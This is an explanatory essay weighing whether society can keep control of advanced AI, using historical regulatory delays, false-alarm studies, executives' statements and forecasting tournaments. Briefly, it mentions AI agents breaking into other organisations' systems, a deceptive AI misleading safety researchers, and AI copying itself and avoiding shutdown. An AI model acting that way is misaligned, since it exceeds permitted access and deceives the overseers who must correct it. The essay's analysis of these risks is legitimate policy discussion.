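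Some warnings also reach the public late or not at all. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two incidents that came to light only later: one in May 2026 at RubyGems, which distributes software, and one in June at an Australian government health portal. People could even pass the point of no return without noticing anything wrong, as *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests.

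When a warning does prompt action, the response may depend on which plans are already available. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the United States reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. *Preparing for a warning shot* draws a more hopeful lesson, that people who prepare good policies beforehand can influence what happens after a disaster. Drafting policy only after a warning would therefore waste much of the warning's value.

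### Can institutions learn fast enough?

Sienicki and Sienicki give a section of their paper to the objection that "Institutions Will Adapt". They agree that aviation, medicine, finance and nuclear energy all developed standards and regulators, and that AI can too. But this shows only that institutions can improve, not that they will improve enough or in time. The paper describes the problem as a gap:

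*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI can do that matters at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for people's ability to understand, restrict and stop it. The gap grows whenever AI's abilities increase faster than control, even if control is also improving. Keeping pace isn't enough if the safeguards were too weak to begin with. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that the two quantities have no common unit, so nobody can calculate the gap, and a hopeful reader could equally suppose that control is well ahead.

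Their account of intervention is easier to apply. Under it, the people responsible must notice a problem, have time to act, have a response that works and be able to do without the system. A government may have the legal power to switch off an AI that runs its payments or power grid but be unable to do so because too many people depend on those services. Keeping a working substitute would make that power usable, and people can arrange one before anything goes wrong.

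AI might also help people learn faster. Researchers can use it to attack a safeguard thousands of times in a week, and a computer can check a mathematical proof no matter who wrote it. But nobody has a comparable way to check that a model will not deceive its makers, so a capable but deceptive AI could mislead researchers in the safety work they gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable systems to oversee more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related idea, having several superintelligences police each other, and object that people would get only one chance to find out whether it worked.

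Much depends on whether this research comes before the systems it is meant to control. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". Faster research makes a short delay more valuable. If AI helped safety researchers work ten times as fast, the 90-day wait that Amodei has proposed would give them the equivalent of about two and a half years at their current pace, though legislatures would still have only 90 days.

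## How much do past successes and the leaders' own word count as evidence?

Nobody can test by experiment whether society would keep control of a superintelligent AI, so optimists rely on indirect evidence. They point out that people made earlier technologies safe, and that executives who know AI well expect people to do so again.

### Choosing the comparison

Cars and airliners killed people suddenly and in public, so the cause was rarely in doubt, but the makers of some products that killed slowly could deny the harm for decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects such cases. The first volume examines when scientists first gave a credible warning about each hazard and when governments acted on it.

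In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust contained sharp, glass-like particles and was injuring workers. In 1998, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, the government decided to ban white asbestos. It had limited the dust in some factories since 1931, so the delay was 33 years rather than 100 if a partial rule counts as action.

Leaded petrol took almost as long. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. America and Europe took 50 to 70 years to phase it out, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist at General Motors, had assured the US government that the average street would probably have no detectable lead, while admitting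 that the company had "no actual experimental data". For decades afterwards, almost all the research came from the industry. Britain ended general sales on 1 January 2000, nearly 17 years after its government first promised to (Lean, The Independent, 1999).

Tobacco companies also offered reassurance. In 1950, British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954, American cigarette makers told newspaper readers that they put customers' health above every other business consideration. They then spent decades disputing the evidence. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year.

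| Hazard | Early warning | Action | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | Decision to ban white asbestos, 1998 | 100 years |
| Leaded petrol in Britain | 1925 (in the US) | End of general sale, 2000 | 75 years |
| Smoking in England | 1950 | Ban in enclosed workplaces, 2007 | 57 years |
| CFCs, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators | 1974 | International treaty, 1987 | 13 years |

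Society eventually produced safeguards in all four cases, so an optimist could count every one as a success. If success means acting before huge numbers of people die, then asbestos, tobacco and cars are failures. A prediction that society will invent safeguards is almost impossible to prove wrong if it has no date.

Different AI harms also resemble different past cases. A crash in which a self-driving car hits someone is much like any other car crash. If chatbots slowly harmed children's development, that would be more like leaded petrol, because the harm would be hard to see in any one child and the companies would hold most of the data.

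The agency's cases can't show how often society ignores a warning. The agency chose hazards that had already proved real, and many of the contributors had spent years working on the hazards they wrote about. A fair count would also have to include warnings about hazards that never materialized.

### How often are alarms false?

The agency asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none convincing enough to include in the first volume. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, gathered 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists could later say with at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist.

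| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four was the American swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died of a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials feared they could not distribute it in time.

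Among the alarms with a clear answer, real risks outnumber false alarms by seven to one. But if all 32 disputed risks turned out to be harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms against 28 real risks. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the review for calling some risks real without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. Hansen and Tickner also define false alarms narrowly. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but they don't count it because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

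Some of the alleged false alarms came from a 1995 book by Wildavsky, a theorist of trial and error and one of its strongest advocates. They include acid rain and global warming, which the review classes as real risks. Trial and error works only if people recognise errors, and Wildavsky seems not to have done so in these cases.

Society should tolerate more false alarms when acting on them does little harm compared with the loss a correct warning could prevent. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow recommended removing the handle of a water pump that he blamed for a cholera outbreak. Most experts rejected his theory, and scientists took another 30 years to identify the mechanism. But if Snow had been wrong, people would only have had to fetch their water elsewhere. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above one in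 a thousand. Even if hundreds of such precautions proved unnecessary, one that prevented a $1 billion loss would more than cover their total cost.

### Why successful prevention can look like a false alarm

Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, also invented CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans within a few years, but DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, disputed the science. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the gases.

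The effort to protect the ozone layer is one of the best examples for the optimists, since researchers discovered a global danger and companies developed substitutes for the chemicals that caused it. But the companies had a strong reason to do so because they expected binding limits. Governments also restricted trade with countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty, and later paid for poorer countries to switch. Countries have now phased out almost 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls, and UN scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

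In 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, a book by the critics Joseph Bast, Peter Hill and Richard Rue still treated ozone depletion as an exaggerated threat. Hansen and Tickner reviewed ozone depletion as one of 88 alleged false alarms and classed it as a real risk.

The year-2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on the day. The European Environment Agency mentions it as a possible false alarm.

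The Y2K flaw was real. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward, watch the program fail and then repair it. A hospital system in Sheffield that had not been properly repaired gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. But Italy and Russia, which prepared much less than the United States, also had few serious failures. Those countries may have depended less on old software or benefited from repairs by foreign suppliers, but some of the American spending was probably unnecessary.

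When a disaster doesn't happen, people can see what prevention cost but not what, if anything, it prevented. The European Environment Agency similarly says that the costs of prevention are usually "tangible" and soon felt, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. If an AI company delays a model and nothing bad follows, its shareholders may conclude that the delay was pointless. The same uncertainty means that people who give bad warnings can always claim their warnings prevented the disaster.

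Both cases support the prediction that society can produce safeguards. They don't support waiting for failures, because people planned these huge repairs and started them before most of the expected harm had occurred. The year-2000 problem was also unusually easy to anticipate because everyone knew the fault and the deadline, whereas nobody knows what fault a future AI might have or when it would cause harm.

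### What survival can and can't show

Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so our history would contain no record of it whether the danger had been large or small. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Some philosophers reject the idea and count survival as ordinary evidence of safety. Even if they are right, survival is weak evidence about new dangers. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. Their chance of surviving that long would have been 92 percent if the risk of extinction had been 0.1 percent a year, and 44 percent if it had been 1 percent. Survival was therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, and people have had powerful AI for a much shorter time.

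Near misses and smaller disasters are more informative than the absence of a catastrophe because people survive them and can count them. If each of the four nuclear near-launches described earlier had a 5 percent chance of starting a war, the chance that at least one would start one was about 19 percent. For the same reason, the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence about containment than the fact that no AI has yet escaped permanently.

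A small calculation shows how little seat belts and speed limits can prove about an irreversible failure. Suppose someone thinks two views of society are equally likely:

- **Society copes with everything.** It makes 95 percent of technologies safe, whatever their failures are like.
- **Society copes with limited failures.** It makes 94 percent of technologies safe if their failures are limited, but only 50 percent if a failure could be irreversible.

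This person then learns that society made 20 technologies safe, all of which had limited failures. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds between the two views by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one view to its probability under the other. Here that ratio is (0.95 ÷ 0.94)^20, or about 1.24, so the odds hardly change.

| What the person has learned | Chance that society copes with everything |
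| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| 20 successes with limited failures | 55% |
| 1 success where failure could have been irreversible | 66% |
| All 21 successes | 70% |

One success in preventing a potentially irreversible failure is stronger evidence than 20 successes in preventing limited ones, provided people would still have been around to notice the failure. The ozone treaty comes fairly close to such a case, because the damage would have been global and lasted for decades. It should therefore reassure people about AI more than the seat belt does.

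If AI could fail irreversibly, the 20 successes at handling limited failures raise this person's estimate that society will cope with AI from 72.5 to about 75 percent. Someone who counted 20 successes out of 20 and ignored the difference between limited and irreversible failures might say 95 percent. That would be about right if AI's failures are all limited, but we can't tell from the car's history whether they will be.

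These inputs are invented, and a person who starts with more confidence in society will end with more. But the evidence is weak whatever the exact numbers are, because the two views predict nearly the same thing about cars. Looking at more cars therefore can't show which view is right.

Another problem with Zuckerberg's comparison with aircraft is that AI is already in use. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make this point in *AI Risk Skepticism*, replying to a similar argument that nobody rushed to write rules for planes before learning how to fly them. They conclude that society has to work on invention and safety together. They also consider history an unreliable basis for optimism about AI. If so, past failures such as asbestos are also unreliable grounds for pessimism about superintelligence.

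### What the leaders stand to gain

Executives know things about AI that outsiders don't, but they also have money at stake. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* points out that Nvidia can sell more chips if AI grows faster and faces fewer restrictions. Huang himself accused others of a commercial motive at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, saying people were talking so much about cybersecurity "because the industry is getting ready to launch some products" and asking "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?"

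Nvidia launched its own security platform for AI agents later that month, so if fear of AI is a sales technique, Nvidia now profits from it too. Nvidia may instead have built the platform because the danger is real, but other companies may have acted for the same reason.

Huang suspects some companies of wanting rules that favour them, and he has urged policymakers to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*. That is good advice, although Huang himself has considerable influence with the Trump administration. Nvidia also supplies chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it earns money from companies that warn about AI.

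The technology industry doesn't usually seem to use fear to sell its products. Obsolete records that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" in 2023 about the arrival of AI as capable as people. In 2018 Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". If talk of extinction helped every AI business, the heads of the largest companies would have had good reason to encourage it. A young company might still gain from such talk, which makes its product sound powerful to investors.

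A person can have a financial interest in a view and still sincerely hold it. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist", and both are probably true. Someone who thought AI was likely to end in disaster would be less inclined to spend a career selling chips for it, so the people who lead such companies are likely to be more hopeful than average.

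A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose an executive has a 95 percent chance of calling AI safe if it is safe, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. Hearing the executive say so should raise the odds that AI is safe by only about a fifth. Statements and actions that go against the speaker's own interests are more persuasive. Amodei's decision to delay training a model is better evidence of sincere concern than another essay would be, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the danger.

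### How the leaders changed their minds

In February 2015, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but by that November he no longer expected extinction and thought the world was heading for its best period ever. Obsolete notes that his tone softened as OpenAI got closer to making a profit. In 2026 he supported a slower pace, after his company's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. This second change deserves more weight than the first because it followed new evidence and went against OpenAI's commercial interest.

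Amodei has reversed himself at least as sharply. In October 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. A year later he said "the last thing we wanna do is slow down", and in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down. Gates was confident in 2023 but alarmed in 2026.

Huang has been the most consistent. In 2023 he said he had never worried about AI and that it was "no different than how microwaves work". But *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) describes a shift in his statements in September 2026. When Trump phoned him on stage at a conference and called fear of AI a hoax, Huang did not repeat the word. He said apocalyptic predictions had no basis in science, and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He then told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero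 and that the industry should go as fast as it could, whatever anyone else did.

Dina dates the first remarks to August, but the Associated Press reported Trump calling AI fears a hoax on 14 September. If that was the same call, Huang's position hardened within a few days.

Huang can consistently believe that a company should stop if it loses control and that no company has lost control. A catastrophe after 2030 would not contradict him either. But he went from saying that others lacked evidence for a disaster to saying that there was no chance of one by 2030, and he gave no new evidence for the stronger claim. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Huang presumably meant "negligible", but that claim would still need evidence.

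### How good are their predictions?

Most of the executives' promises about safety have no deadline, but the following predictions by technology leaders did.

| Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Gates, January 2004: spam will be solved in two years | Wrong. Filters improved, but spam was still most of the world's email in 2006 |
| Zuckerberg, April 2018: in five to ten years, AI will be able to judge some of the nuances of hate speech | Right about the tools. In January 2025 Meta cut back their use for less serious violations |
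| Mustafa Suleyman, June 2023: language models will have largely stopped hallucinating by 2025 | Wrong. They made fewer such errors but had not nearly stopped |
| OpenAI, July 2023: it aims to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence in four years | Due in July 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible within a year |
| Amodei, July 2023: in two to three years, AI may be able to supply the missing steps for a biological attack | Partly right. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule this out |
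| Huang, 2023: AI that can reason is two to three years away | It came sooner. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 |
| Zuckerberg, April 2024: nothing the field works on in the next year will come close to an existential risk | Apparently right, though he had to look only a year ahead |

*Obsolete* quotes the last two, which are more about what AI would be able to do than about safety. The table is too small to measure anyone's skill, and a different selection could look better or worse. In these cases, the leaders predicted AI's abilities better than they predicted when a problem would be gone.

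"Solved" is a demanding standard, and Gates could fairly say that filters now hide most spam from most people. But spam was a nuisance, so the solution could arrive years late without serious harm. Zuckerberg correctly predicted the tool for handling hate speech, but Meta later decided to rely on it less, so correctly predicting a safeguard doesn't show that companies will use it.

### Forecasters with less at stake

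People who don't run AI companies disagree even more widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, ran a tournament with 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

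The institute then tried to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

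| Median estimate | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The best near-term question they found for narrowing it was whether METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, so people may disagree about AI in 2030 nearly as much as they do now.

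The institute identified four main sources of disagreement between the groups: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The executives' prediction is about the last of these. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the project, three gave the same argument as Pichai, saying that politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

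Disagreement about society's response can hardly explain the whole gap, though. Suppose both groups saw a 25 percent chance of AI that would cause such a catastrophe unless society stopped it. To reach their final estimates, the worried group would have to expect society to fail 80 percent of the time, and the sceptics about 0.5 percent of the time. Few people disagree that much about society alone, so the sceptics must also have thought such AI was less likely to appear.

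The two groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group recalled that large mammals died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Neither comparison obviously fits software that people build and sell.

Values seem to matter less. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to compare the arguments of optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they differed mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. Evidence could in principle settle such differences, even if eight weeks of debate did not.

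Superforecasters have an advantage over executives because they have usually built their reputations on being right, whatever the answer was. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also gives a reason to trust them over experts on catastrophe. Superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their predictions fail, while the experts may never learn that they are too pessimistic. Pessimists may also be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI also gave high estimates for another catastrophe that seems largely unrelated.

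But superforecasters learned their skill on elections, wars and prices, and nobody has had practice at predicting extinction. They have also underestimated AI progress. A follow-up in September 2025 found that they had given, on average, only a 9.7 percent chance to AI test results that then occurred, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts underestimated it too, though by less. Superforecasters could still be right about extinction, but their low estimates rested partly on expecting AI to arrive later than it has.

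AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting either, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) acknowledges. In this survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The paper also cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

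A single percentage can therefore suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends giving a range where the main problem is ignorance. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. An honest estimate for AI may need a similarly wide range, which would fit neither Huang's zero nor a confident prediction of doom.

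The sceptics' low figure also leaves out many terrible outcomes that people would survive. When the institute asked both groups about the next thousand years and included huge falls in population and very low well-being, the median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance of disaster and the median worried participant 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics took these longer-term dangers seriously. Many sceptics also found their own estimates for this century worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."
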